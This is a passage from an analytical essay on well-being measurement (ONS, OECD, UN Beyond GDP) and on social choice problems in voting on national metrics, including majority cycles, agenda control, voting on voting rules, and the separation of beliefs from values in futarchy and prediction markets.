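In November 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, invited the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to develop measures of national well-being. For nearly five months, the office asked the public "what matters to you?" According to the ONS's *Measuring what matters* (2011), it received about 34,000 contributions, more than 7,900 of them completed questionnaires, and held 175 events for about 7,250 people, including schoolchildren, hospital patients and residents of sheltered housing. Anyone could take part, and the office warned that the answers did not necessarily represent the population.

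Staff counted how many people chose each item on a list and looked for common themes in what others had written. This method shows how many people care about health but not how much income they would give up for it. The most common answers were health, personal relationships, job satisfaction and economic security, and the environment. Education was also among the most common answers when the question was what national measures should include. The statisticians did not expect so many people to write about religion, or most of those who mentioned the environment to be thinking of local green spaces.

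The office also asked how to present the results. More than a third of online respondents wanted a small selection of measures, more than a quarter wanted a large set, and fewer than a fifth wanted a single number. The statisticians then chose the measures, with advice from a forum of more than 40 policymakers, academics, business leaders and others. They looked for measures that were accurate, up to date, comparable across countries, and acceptable to both experts and the public. Citizens therefore influenced the topics, but the office decided how to measure them. It now publishes 59 measures every year and seven headline measures every quarter, according to the ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026).

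The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lets people set their own weights on its Better Life Index, a website launched in 2011. Users rate the importance of 11 aspects of life from 0 to 10, and the site uses those ratings to rank countries. According to the OECD's guide to the *Better Life Index*, the site divides each rating by the sum of that user's ratings to produce a weight. A user who gives 10 to knowledge and skills and 5 to each of the other ten aspects gives knowledge and skills a weight of 10/60, or about 17%, and each of the others about 8%.

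About 130,000 users had shared their ratings with the OECD by the end of 2017. Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018), in *What matters the most to people?*, found that users gave the most weight to health, followed by life satisfaction, education and work–life balance. Income came ninth. Men gave more weight to income than women did, and North Americans put life satisfaction ahead of health. The sample was far from representative, as only 41% of users were women and 57% were between 15 and 34. The site also could not tell whether someone had submitted ratings twice. Users did not have to make explicit trade-offs, and may not have realised that raising one rating reduces the weight of everything else.

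The OECD has not merged these ratings into official weights. Each user gets a personal index, while the organisation's own report on well-being, *How's Life?*, presents separate indicators. Balestra and colleagues explain that the OECD lacks some of the statistics it would need to combine the indicators properly, and that combining them would involve potentially controversial choices. The OECD still makes some choices of this kind on the website, where users weight the 11 aspects but the OECD gives equal weight to the indicators within each aspect, of which there are up to three. Under work and job quality, for example, the employment rate, the gender wage gap and long working hours count the same.

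The United Nations is trying to agree on one list of indicators for every country. In May 2025, after member states had asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP, its secretary-general appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, made up mostly of economists and statisticians. The group's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes 31 indicators, including healthy life expectancy, loneliness, air pollution and the share of wealth owned by the richest 1%. The group consulted governments, academics and civil society, and ran an open online survey. The UN's *Consultations on Beyond GDP* reports that this reached over 6,000 stakeholders, who sent hundreds of comments. Many of them wanted the environment to be more prominent. The experts took the comments into account but had no formula for combining them, and chose the indicators themselves. They preferred indicators that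 countries already produce, and took almost half from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals.

The group also recommended developing a few headline figures, but its members could not agree on any. One of the two possibilities they describe adjusts household income for inequality. The other makes the same adjustment, then lowers the result if health, environmental quality or another dimension falls short of a benchmark. This second option requires weights that reflect people's preferences, which researchers have yet to estimate for some dimensions.

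Member states will decide what happens to the proposal. The UN (2026) reports that a discussion paper in September drew on more than 160 submissions from governments, researchers and other organisations. Some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single composite index. Talks resumed in November to negotiate a General Assembly resolution. There is demand for a simpler measure. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed research on alternatives to GDP and found that the most common recommendation was to develop one or more headline indicators.

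### Choosing between the policies that remain

A government that relies on separate indicators must still adopt either A or B. If it adopts A, it acts as if health's weight were below 3/7, and if it adopts B, as if the weight were above 3/7. Citizens can see and argue about the weights in an index, but officials using separate indicators may apply weights that nobody has stated and that they have not noticed themselves. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP accepts much of this criticism. It acknowledges that a dashboard of indicators does not show whether a country is better off overall when some rise and others fall, and that building an index makes the trade-offs more explicit.

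Unstated weights can also change from one decision to the next. Suppose a country's current policy, E, scores 8 for income and 3 for health. E is better than B under some acceptable weights and worse under others, so a government could reasonably switch to B. A few years later, another government could just as reasonably switch from B to A. Income would then be back at 8, but health would have fallen from 3 to 2. To prevent this, officials need to remember what they gave up and refuse any policy that is worse than one they have already abandoned. The public explanations that Patty and Penn call for would help, because they leave a record of earlier trade-offs.

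Minimum thresholds leave officials with fewer choices. If citizens decide that the health score must be at least 3, the government cannot adopt A, and B is the only maximal policy left. Citizens can vote on a threshold without naming a weight, and if their preferences are single-peaked, the median proposal will beat every other. The UN list includes some indicators based on thresholds, such as the share of people below a poverty line. But a threshold is a crude kind of weighting. Under this one, raising health from 2.9 to 3 justifies any loss of income, but raising it from 3 to 4 justifies none. Thresholds can also exclude every option. If citizens also required an income score of at least 6, none of policies A to D would pass, and officials would have to decide which threshold to break.

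Constraints rule out certain actions or kinds of damage whatever the benefits. Human rights are the clearest example. The UN group says that violations such as torture and forced disappearances "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", and it wants institutional safeguards as well as indicators. It also lists respect for planetary boundaries, the environmental limits within which people can live safely, as a foundational principle. It keeps these limits separate because a total can hide serious losses. If a country adds up all its forms of wealth, new factories can offset lost forests in the total, so its path may seem sustainable while it does irreversible harm. A constraint avoids this problem only if a court or other body can enforce it. People may also disagree about where to set the limit, as they do about weights.

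The thresholds and constraints will leave some choices open, and citizens could settle these by voting. If only A and B remain, there is no risk of a cycle. Citizens could instead vote every few years on the acceptable range of weights. Narrowing health's range to between 0.3 and 0.4 would select A, while a range between 0.5 and 0.6 would select B. Officials would then have less room to apply their own weights, and voters who disliked the results could change the range at the next vote.

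Public bodies already revise their indicators without a vote. The UK put more emphasis on inequality, including the gender pay gap and unpaid care work, after the Covid-19 pandemic. In February 2026 the ONS introduced a simpler framework, which Heys (2026) presented in *How the ONS is streamlining its approach to national well-being*. The UN group wants the international statistical community to refine its list periodically, under the UN Statistical Commission. In all three cases the public could comment or submit ratings, but nobody asked citizens to make a binding decision on the indicators, minimum thresholds or a range of weights.

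## Whether voting on metrics avoids the cycles found among policies

Voting on metrics can reproduce the majority cycles found among policies, even though metrics seem easier to agree on. People who would fight over a new motorway may all accept that health matters, but a society that adopts a metric also commits itself to whichever policy scores highest on it. Citizens who can foresee that policy therefore have a reason to vote for the metric that selects the policy they want. If everyone votes this way, a majority cycle among the policies becomes a cycle among the metrics.

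### Preferences for metrics that come from policies

Suppose a region can afford one of three projects, and forecasters agree on how each would score out of ten.

| Project | Income | Health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Hospital | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Wetland | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Maximising income means building the motorway, maximising health means building the hospital, and maximising environmental quality means restoring the wetland. The region has three groups of equal size.

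| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | motorway | hospital | wetland |
| Group 2 | hospital | wetland | motorway |
| Group 3 | wetland | motorway | hospital |

Majorities of two to one prefer the motorway to the hospital, the hospital to the wetland and the wetland to the motorway. If the region votes on metrics instead, each group ranks them in the same order as the corresponding projects. Group 1, for example, ranks income first, health second and environment third. Income then beats health, health beats environment and environment beats income, each by two to one.

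Let π(*m*) be the policy that scores highest on metric *m*. A citizen with induced preferences prefers metric *m* to metric *m*′ exactly when they prefer π(*m*) to π(*m*′). If each metric selects a different policy and citizens may rank the policies in any way, they may also rank the metrics in any way, so Arrow's theorem applies to the vote on metrics as it does to a vote on policies. Similarly, if one of the three projects beat both of the others, its metric would beat both of the other metrics.

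An induced preference may reveal little about what a citizen values. Group 1 might be commuters who think health matters most but vote for income because they want the motorway. Even if all three groups thought health mattered most, their votes would still form the cycle, because they depend only on which projects each group wants.

Voting on metrics can produce a cycle that a vote on policies would avoid. Suppose the region could also build a railway, which scores 7 on all three metrics and which every group ranks second. The railway beats each of the other projects by two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. But it doesn't have the highest score on any single metric, so a vote on income, health and environment cannot select it, and the three metrics still form a cycle. A ballot of single metrics leaves out compromises such as an index with equal weights, which would select the railway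 and would beat each of the three metrics in a vote.

### Riker's argument about institutions

Many political scientists hoped that institutions such as a constitution or parliamentary rules could make the results of majority voting steady even if voters' preferences were unstable. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, agreed that institutions were worth studying for this reason, but he called them "congealed tastes". People choose rules for the results they expect from them, so those who keep losing under one set of rules will try to replace it. In a passage quoted in *Egypt and Social Choice* (2011), he concluded that rules are "just more alternatives in the policy space", and differ only in that their instability probably takes longer to show.

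A metric that determines which policies a government adopts is a rule in Riker's sense. In the example, while income is the objective, groups 2 and 3 would both rather have the wetland than the motorway, so they have a reason to make environment the objective instead, and enough votes to do it. Groups 1 and 2 then have the same reason to replace environment with health. Rubinstein's *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* (1980) describes the fear behind much of this literature, that a society without a stable outcome might cycle continuously.

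Riker's argument is sound if citizens know what each metric would lead to, the metrics lead to at least three different policies, and the losers can soon force another vote. If any of these assumptions fails, voting on metrics can be more orderly than voting on policies.

### Menus that lead to only two policies

Suppose the menu consists of income, employment and health, and that maximising employment, like maximising income, would mean building the motorway. Citizens with induced preferences are then indifferent between income and employment. Groups 1 and 3 prefer the motorway to the hospital, so the majority ranking is consistent, with income and employment tied and each beating health by two to one. A longer menu would also give a consistent ranking if every metric on it led to one of these two projects, because a cycle needs at least three policies.

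Majority rule also has its strongest justification when there are only two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is then the only rule that meets four conditions, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The rule must accept every combination of votes, treat all voters alike and treat both options alike. Also, a voter who switches to an option must never harm it, and must break a tie in its favour. May's theorem does not account for how much people care. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have shown that if some voters have more at stake than others, the rule that produces the most total utility weights each vote in proportion to the voter's stake.

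With the menu shortened in this way, the region builds the motorway even though two-thirds of its citizens would rather have the wetland. They can't vote for the wetland because no metric on the menu leads to it. Their preferences still form a cycle, but the vote doesn't reveal it.

Metrics that lead to the same policy can also divide its supporters. Lizka V (2021) warns in *Issues with futarchy* that several proxies for one value might split the vote or count the value twice. If the two-thirds who prefer the motorway divided evenly between income, employment and productivity, each would get 22% of first choices, and health would win a plurality vote with 33%. Pairwise majority voting avoids this problem.

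### Voting before the policies are known

Citizens who cannot tell which policies a metric will favour have to judge it in some other way. In their 1962 book on constitutions, *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock argued that such uncertainty makes agreement easier. A constitutional rule will govern a long series of decisions, and people cannot know which side they will be on in most of them, so they have reason to prefer a rule that works tolerably well whichever side they are on. But people must have some idea of how a rule will work before they can estimate how much it will burden them, as the chapter *The Structure of the Models* explains. Similarly, a citizen may know that maximising income would lead to the motorway this year without knowing what it would lead to over the next twenty years.

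A little uncertainty does not remove the cycle. Suppose each group gains 10 from its favourite project, 5 from its second choice and nothing from its last. Citizens believe that with probability *r* each metric will lead to the project they expect, and otherwise to one of the three at random. Group 1's expected gain is then 5*r* higher from income than from health, and 5*r* higher from health than from environment. The order is the same as before, however small *r* is. But the differences shrink as *r* falls, so other considerations can outweigh them.

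Suppose everyone also thinks, on general grounds, that health is worth 1 more as the objective than either of the other metrics. Group 1 then prefers health to income if 5*r* is less than 1, which means *r* is below 0.2. In that case, groups 1 and 2 both prefer health to either other metric, so health is the Condorcet winner. When *r* is above 0.2, the cycle returns. Uncertainty therefore helps avoid cycles when it is deep and when people's general views are more alike than their interests.

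People's general views may not be very alike. In the first cycle, among income, health and environment, the three groups could simply have cared about different things. Experts disagree about general principles too, and Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri (2025) point out that specialists in voting theory have not agreed on which criteria a voting rule should satisfy. Their paper, *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria*, studies a method that does not need such agreement. People rank the criteria, and a formula then ranks the options by the criteria each one meets. In one example, three voters rank six criteria for voting rules, and the Borda count combines their rankings. The method avoids cycles and gives up Arrow's independence condition because the Borda count does both.

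Judging on general grounds could still lead to better choices. Hanson argues that people's intuitions about particular cases contain many errors, and that an explicit measure of welfare can smooth these out, just as a simple curve drawn through scattered data can be more accurate than the individual points. The larger the errors, the simpler the measure should be. This is a good reason to vote on metrics if citizens think about what matters in general, but it doesn't apply to commuters who choose a metric because it leads to a motorway.

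The uncertainty is also hard to preserve. A construction company may know which metric would win it a contract, and can tell its supporters. Good public forecasts would also reduce the uncertainty, so if a system became better at predicting the results of policies, as futarchy is meant to, people could more easily vote for a metric to get a particular policy.

### Changing the metric rarely

If citizens vote on the metric only once every ten years, a cycle through three metrics takes thirty years. By then the projects, the forecasts and many of the voters will have changed. Long intervals also make it harder to foresee what a metric will lead to, so people are more likely to judge it on general grounds.

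A society can also require more than a simple majority to replace the metric. In the example, each majority is exactly two-thirds, so a three-quarters rule would block every change. A cycle of *k* metrics is impossible if each replacement needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters. Fewer than 1/*k* of the voters would then fail to support each step, so those who fail to support at least one of the *k* steps would make up less than 100% of the voters. At least one person would therefore have to support every step, which nobody with a consistent ranking of the metrics would do. The threshold rises from two-thirds for three metrics to 90% for ten.

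These measures stop the region from cycling through metrics, but they do not make the metric in force a better choice. Under a three-quarters rule, whichever of the three metrics the region adopts first will stay, even though two-thirds of the citizens prefer another. Lizka V adds that an official metric might make a society's values harder to revise, because people build policies and identities around it. But a regular vote on the metric would give them a clear way to change it.

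A society also cannot be sure that its limits on change will last. Shepsle (2016) argues in *The Rules of the Game* that a self-governing group cannot commit itself to its own rules, because the people who made them can amend or ignore them. The US Senate's standing rules require two-thirds of the senators present and voting to end debate on a change to those rules. But Shepsle describes how a simple majority could get around this at the start of a new Congress. The majority leader would declare the Senate a new body, not bound by its predecessor's rules, and a majority would vote to uphold the claim.

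Senate history also shows that a rule can last for more than a century. In 1806, while tidying up its rules, the Senate removed, possibly by accident, the motion that would have let a simple majority end a debate. From then until 1917, it could end a debate only by unanimous consent. Riker would regard this as slow instability, but a metric that lasted as long would be stable enough for most purposes.

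### Misreported rankings

Citizens who vote for a metric because of the policies they expect it to produce may also gain by misreporting which metric they want. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if three or more metrics can win and people may rank them in any order, every rule that picks a single winner will sometimes let a voter gain this way, unless the rule has a dictator.

For example, suppose a committee has one member from each of the three groups. The rule compares income with health, then compares the winner with environment. If all three members report their induced preferences honestly, income beats health, environment beats income, and the region restores the wetland. This is the worst result for the member from group 1, who wants the motorway most and the hospital second. If that member instead ranks health first, income second and environment third, health beats both income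 and environment with the votes of the members from groups 1 and 2, and the region builds the hospital.

The member from group 3 now gets their last choice, the hospital, and can't prevent it, because the other two outvote them in both rounds. Two of the three ballots put health first, but one of those two came from a member who wanted a motorway and voted that way to stop a wetland.

In a direct majority vote between two metrics, by contrast, nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less. This is another advantage of a short menu, but a short menu also gives more power to whoever writes it.

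### Control of the menu

When preferences form a cycle, whoever picks the two metrics on the ballot can choose the result. A vote between income and health leads to the motorway, one between health and environment leads to the hospital, and one between environment and income leads to the wetland. The winner gets two-thirds of the vote each time, so an official could present any of the three projects as the result of a fair vote.

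The author has even more power if they can also define the metrics. The project that is best for total income might not be best for median income, and the same might be true of life expectancy and years lived in good health. A small change in a definition could make a new policy attainable, or rule out one that was attainable before, without most voters noticing.

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle 1980) summed up the recent mathematical results as "anything can happen", since majority rule almost never has a stable outcome unless something restricts people's preferences. But evidence from real elections suggests that people's preferences are usually restricted enough to produce a Condorcet winner. Whoever writes the menu then has less power, and can defeat the Condorcet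 winner only by leaving it off the menu, which its supporters can see.

A society could let citizens add metrics by petition. This would make it harder to leave out a popular metric, but would also bring back the third option that makes a cycle possible. The society therefore has to choose between a closed menu, which gives power to whoever writes it, and an open one, which may not have a stable winner.

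### Voting on the voting rule

Since the winning metric can depend on the voting rule, citizens might want to vote on the rule as well. That vote settled nothing among the nine citizens described earlier, because each of plurality, the run-off and the Borda count selected itself. Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* gives a similar example with 19 voters and four options. Four rules choose four different options, and each rule selects itself when it is used to vote on the rules.

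The economist Semih Koray used self-selection as a test of a voting rule's consistency. People rank the available rules by the options those rules would choose, and a rule passes if it selects itself when people use it to choose between itself and its rivals. (If several rules would choose the same option, it need only select itself under one way of breaking the ties.) In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, Koray (2000) considered rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous choices. He showed that with three or more options, only dictatorships pass for every profile of preferences and against every finite set of rivals.

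Voters who use the Borda count to choose a voting rule may reject the Borda count itself. Suppose two voters rank five options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, and a third ranks them *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. The Borda count chooses *b*, with 9 points to 8 for *a*. If the first voter were a dictator, the choice would be *a*, which two of the three voters prefer to *b*. So if the three use the Borda count to decide between the Borda count and this dictatorship, the dictatorship wins.

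Koray and Slinko also studied what happens when the rival rules are more reasonable, since no society would put a dictatorship on the ballot. One version excludes every rival that might choose an option when everyone prefers another. Only dictatorships and one other kind of rule then pass. The other kind is an unattractive way to choose a national objective, because it picks one voter and chooses that voter's least favourite among the options that no one could replace without making someone worse off.

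Koray's theorem shows that no ordinary voting rule can always be justified by its own results, so citizens need some other reason to accept the rule they use. It does not show that voting on metrics is pointless. Income, health and environment can each be justified by their own results, so this test cannot help the region choose between them. For example, if the region asks which objective would raise income most, the answer is income, because that objective leads to the motorway, which has the highest income score. Health and environment pass in the same way.

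Barbera and Jackson set a weaker test in *Choosing How to Choose* (2000, published as a journal article in 2004). They consider votes between a status quo and a proposed change, where the voting rule is a quota, the number of votes the change needs. A quota is self-stable if no other quota has enough support to replace it under the existing one. When voters choose a quota, they know how likely each person is to favour change, but not what the proposals will be. Barbera and Jackson argue that votes on rules matter only at this stage, because once people know what they want, a group large enough to replace majority rule is also large enough to win under it. Similarly, votes on metrics become, in effect, votes on policies once everyone can foresee the results.

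If everyone is equally likely to favour change, simple majority rule is self-stable, and with an odd number of voters it is the only self-stable quota. If some people are more likely than others to favour change, simple majority rule may not be self-stable. In one example, six of ten voters almost always want change and four almost never do. The six would prefer a quota of four, and they could introduce it under simple majority rule, which requires six votes. The other four could then raise the quota again. Only quotas of seven and eight are self-stable in this example.

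Some societies have no self-stable quota. Suppose three of five voters each have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, the fourth has a 3/8 chance and the fifth 3/16. Under a quota of two, the fourth and fifth voters can raise it to three, but the other three voters can then lower it back to two. The quota can move back and forth even though every voter's preferences over quotas are single-peaked, because each change of quota also changes how many votes the next change needs.

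A separate, stricter rule for amendments can solve the problem. Simple majority rule for ordinary business is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity. Requiring a two-thirds majority is often enough but can fail when opinion is lopsided. The stricter rule must also be hard to change. In California, taxes and bonds for schools once needed a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters approved a proposition that lowered it to 55%.

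A society that wants a lasting objective should therefore make it harder to change than ordinary laws, and make sure that no easier vote can remove that protection. Barbera and Jackson's guarantees do not fully carry over to metrics, because quotas can be ordered along a line and metrics may not be. They also say that their theory shows which constitutions can last, not which are good.

Their model gives everyone an equal vote. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) drops this assumption, and its results are much worse for democracy. Suppose five people use majority rule, and each is equally likely to be for or against any future proposal. Each gets their way 68.75% of the time. If three of them take over all decisions and use majority rule among themselves, each of the three gets their way 75% of the time, so they have a reason to make the change and enough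 votes to do it.

The group that holds power can then shrink further. Two of the three would do just as well if proposals passed only when both of them agreed, or if either of them could pass a proposal alone. If they accept these changes out of indifference, one of them can then pass a proposal to become dictator. Gafni proves that in this setting only a dictatorship is safe from replacement when indifferent voters may vote either way. The result depends on voters' beliefs and on how they vote when indifferent, and almost any reasonable rule would survive under some beliefs. But the result gives a society that votes on its objective a strong reason to prevent those votes from changing the right to vote.

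Gafni also doubts that a stricter amendment rule offers much protection by itself, because ordinary votes control budgets, appointments and emergency powers. A legislature that could not replace health as the national objective might still cut the budget of the office that measures it, or appoint a director who would measure it differently.

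## Whether values can be settled separately from forecasts

A society can settle its values and its forecasts separately, but only if it is sometimes willing to reject a policy that every citizen wants. People can favour the same policy because they make opposite predictions about it, and a system that combines everyone's values in one step and everyone's predictions in another cannot always adopt such a policy.

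Futarchy relies on separating values from forecasts. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson says that voting on values would stay as it is, while betting on beliefs would partly replace the lobbyists, think tanks and party strategists who now help turn voters' wishes into bills.

### A policy that everyone wants and the system rejects

Suppose a policy would help Ann and harm Bob if oil prices rise, and do the opposite if they don't. Ann thinks the probability that prices will rise is 0.9, and Bob thinks it is 0.1.

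| | Effect in S | Effect otherwise | Probability of S | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1 | −1.5 | 0.9 | +0.75 |
| Bob | −1.5 | +1 | 0.1 | +0.75 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | any | −0.5 |

Ann expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.75. Bob expects the same gain, because he is just as confident of the outcome that suits him. Both want the policy, but it lowers their total welfare by 0.5 whether or not prices rise, so a system that maximises total welfare rejects it. Traders in a futarchy could disagree completely about oil prices and still agree that the policy would lower total welfare.

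Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that the conflict is general. They considered groups that decide as a rational individual would, by assigning probabilities to states of the world and utilities to outcomes, then choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. They set four conditions:

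1. The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
2. The group's values depend only on its members' values.
3. If the members' beliefs are unanimous, the group shares them.
4. The group's choices are Pareto optimal, so it never picks a policy when everyone prefers another.

Only dictatorial ways of combining beliefs meet all four. The group must always adopt one particular member's probabilities, whatever the others think.

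Policies that affect only one person help to explain why. Suppose that under some policy Ann would gain 1 in S and lose 2 otherwise, while Bob would be unaffected. Ann expects to gain 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and Bob doesn't mind, so the group should not reject the policy. But if the group gave S a probability of 0.5, it would expect Ann to lose 0.5 and would reject it. By varying the gains and losses, we can show that the group must give S Ann's probability, 0.9. Policies that affect only Bob show in the same way that the group must give S his probability, 0.1. The group can escape this contradiction only by giving Ann or Bob no weight.

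Even this escape fails if the group must also adopt any policy that one person wants and nobody opposes, because the group can then no longer ignore anyone. Mongin reports in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that this stronger condition makes the task logically impossible unless people have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

Even small disagreements about forecasts can cause the problem. Suppose people hold a range of probabilities, so that Ann accepts anything from 0.5 to 0.9 and Bob anything from 0.1 to 0.6. Earlier work showed that a society can then give weight to both of them if it uses only probabilities in the overlap and leaves some policies unranked. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that an overlap is not enough when people find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others.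 Unless everyone agrees on a most plausible forecast, society must ignore somebody, even if the best guesses are 0.50 and 0.51.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The usual reply is that Ann and Bob's agreement should not count. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls agreement spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. He imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect a flood of foreign goods and people to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to fund the bridge.

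Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, his expected value from fighting is 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so he prefers to fight. They cannot both be right, since their true chances add up to 100%. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society should not use the agreement to justify the duel, but not that the duel shouldn't take place.

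This reply is persuasive in the case of Ann and Bob, because the policy is certain to harm one of them more than it helps the other. But that judgment requires an interpersonal comparison. Without one, we could only say that one of them will regret the policy.

Other theorists prefer to keep the Pareto condition. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) describes how Yves Sprumont combines people's preferences over uncertain policies directly, without separating their beliefs from their values. Society then respects every unanimous preference, but no longer maximises expected welfare. A futarchy could not use this approach, because its markets need a welfare measure to forecast.

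One reason not to separate values from forecasts is that the two can be hard to tell apart even in one person. Someone who pays a lot for flood insurance may think a flood is likely, or may need the money badly if one happens. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that the impossibility disappears if the value of money can vary without restriction with the state of the world. But a person's choices then no longer reveal their probabilities, so there may be no definite beliefs to combine. A weaker version of the impossibility returns under extra assumptions that determine the probabilities.

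### Different rules for values and beliefs

To exclude spurious agreement, Gilboa and colleagues apply Pareto indifference only to choices between policies whose outcomes depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, Ann and Bob's society would give S a probability of 0.5, and neither would be a dictator.

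Averaging probabilities works badly when new information arrives. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates this with another duel.

| | Gentleman 1 is stronger | Gentleman 2 is stronger | Gentleman 2 has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gentleman 2's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

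Both men then learn that neither has a better weapon. The group had thought it five times as likely that gentleman 1 was stronger as that gentleman 2 was, so it should now put the probability that gentleman 1 is stronger at 0.83. But the two men's own updated probabilities are 0.94 and 0.50, which average 0.72. A government that averaged forecasts could therefore plan to adopt a policy if it received a particular piece of news, then decide against the policy when the news arrived.

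Dietrich proves that, under a few mild conditions, a group can avoid these reversals only by adding up values and taking a geometric average of beliefs. With two people and equal weights, this means multiplying their probabilities for each state, taking the square root and rescaling the results to sum to one. The group then gives gentleman 1 a probability of about 0.80 whether it averages before or after the news.

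Ordinary averages can also mislead when people agree on a probability only because each lacks something the other knows. Suppose a river's pollution must come from a factory, a farm or a sewer, all equally likely at first. Ann has ruled out the factory and Bob the farm, so each gives the sewer a probability of 0.5. The ordinary average of their beliefs is also 0.5, yet together they know that it is the sewer. A geometric average would correctly identify the sewer, because it gives zero probability to any source that either of them has ruled out. In the published version of their paper, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) raise this kind of objection to the restricted Pareto condition of Gilboa and colleagues. They argue that choosing a welfare function is an ethical problem, that forming collective beliefs is an epistemic one, and that a single theorem need not solve both.

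Suppose the Pareto condition applies only to policies that depend on events to which everyone gives almost the same probability, however different their other beliefs. For example, people who make very different forecasts of tomorrow's temperature should all give a probability of about one half to its tenth decimal place being even. Society's welfare function must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but there are no limits on society's beliefs. If the condition instead applies only to policies with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order, and each person has definite probabilities, society's probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. This version places no limits on the welfare function.

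These results support keeping the vote on values separate from forecasting, since a society can choose a rule for one without fixing the rule for the other. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also supports limiting the Pareto condition to people with the same tastes. It shows that agreement can be spurious even among people who consider the same set of probabilities plausible.

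### What a betting price combines

In a futarchy the collective belief is a market price, which depends on more than people's beliefs. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) finds that traders' wealth and willingness to take risks also affect it. The exact formula varies with the model:

- Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, study traders whose aversion to risk does not change with their wealth. The price is then a geometric average of their beliefs, with more weight on those who tolerate more risk. If Ann and Bob are equally cautious, the price of a bet on S is 0.50. If Ann tolerates twice as much risk, it is about 0.68.
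- In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), the price reflects an average weighted by wealth. If Ann is three times as rich as Bob, it implies a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.
- In the simplest market in *Condorcet Markets* (2023), traders stake everything they have. With equal wealth, the price settles at 0.60 when 60% of them think the event is more likely than that.

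Strictly speaking, a market breaks Hylland and Zeckhauser's condition that group beliefs depend only on individual beliefs. But if we hold everyone's wealth and attitude to risk fixed, the price depends only on beliefs, and no single trader has to dictate it. The theorem then implies that the system will sometimes violate the Pareto condition by rejecting what everyone wants, as it did with Ann and Bob.

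Traders' values can also affect the forecast. Pennock and Wellman assume that a dollar is worth the same to a trader in every state of the world. Suppose instead that a farmer thinks a drought has a probability of 0.2 and would find a dollar twice as useful during a drought. The farmer would pay up to 33 cents for an asset that pays a dollar in a drought, because at that price the expected benefit, 0.2 × 2 × 0.67, equals the expected cost, 0.8 × 0.33. Traders with no stake in the drought could profit by selling to the farmer, which would push the price back towards their own probability estimates, but only if they have enough money.

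However, a public price can remove spurious agreement. If Ann and Bob both accepted a market price of 0.5 for S, each would expect to lose 0.25 from the policy, so neither would want it. They would have reason to take the price seriously if markets usually forecast well. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* cites a study of companies in which experts' forecasts had a mean squared error 25% higher than the markets'.

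Sharing information matters even when people already agree. Mongin imagines an urn in which, say, one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an official asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who draws a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, so they answer "odd". If both say "odd", the official can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and their unanimous forecast is wrong. The two people would realise this too if they heard each other's answers.

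A society that uses betting markets to make forecasts must also accept that wealthier people can influence those forecasts more. Hanson concedes that elites would have disproportionate influence in the betting, but sees no reason to expect them to have more than they do under existing institutions. Their influence over the objective would be the same as it is today.

### Voting on separate criteria

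A society could divide its decisions up differently, by agreeing on what a good policy must do and then voting on whether a proposal does each of those things. This can produce the discursive dilemma, in which a majority accepts each premise of an argument but a majority rejects its conclusion. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) gives a more extreme case. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which the law requires if the defendant had a duty to take care, was negligent and caused harm as a result.

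| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
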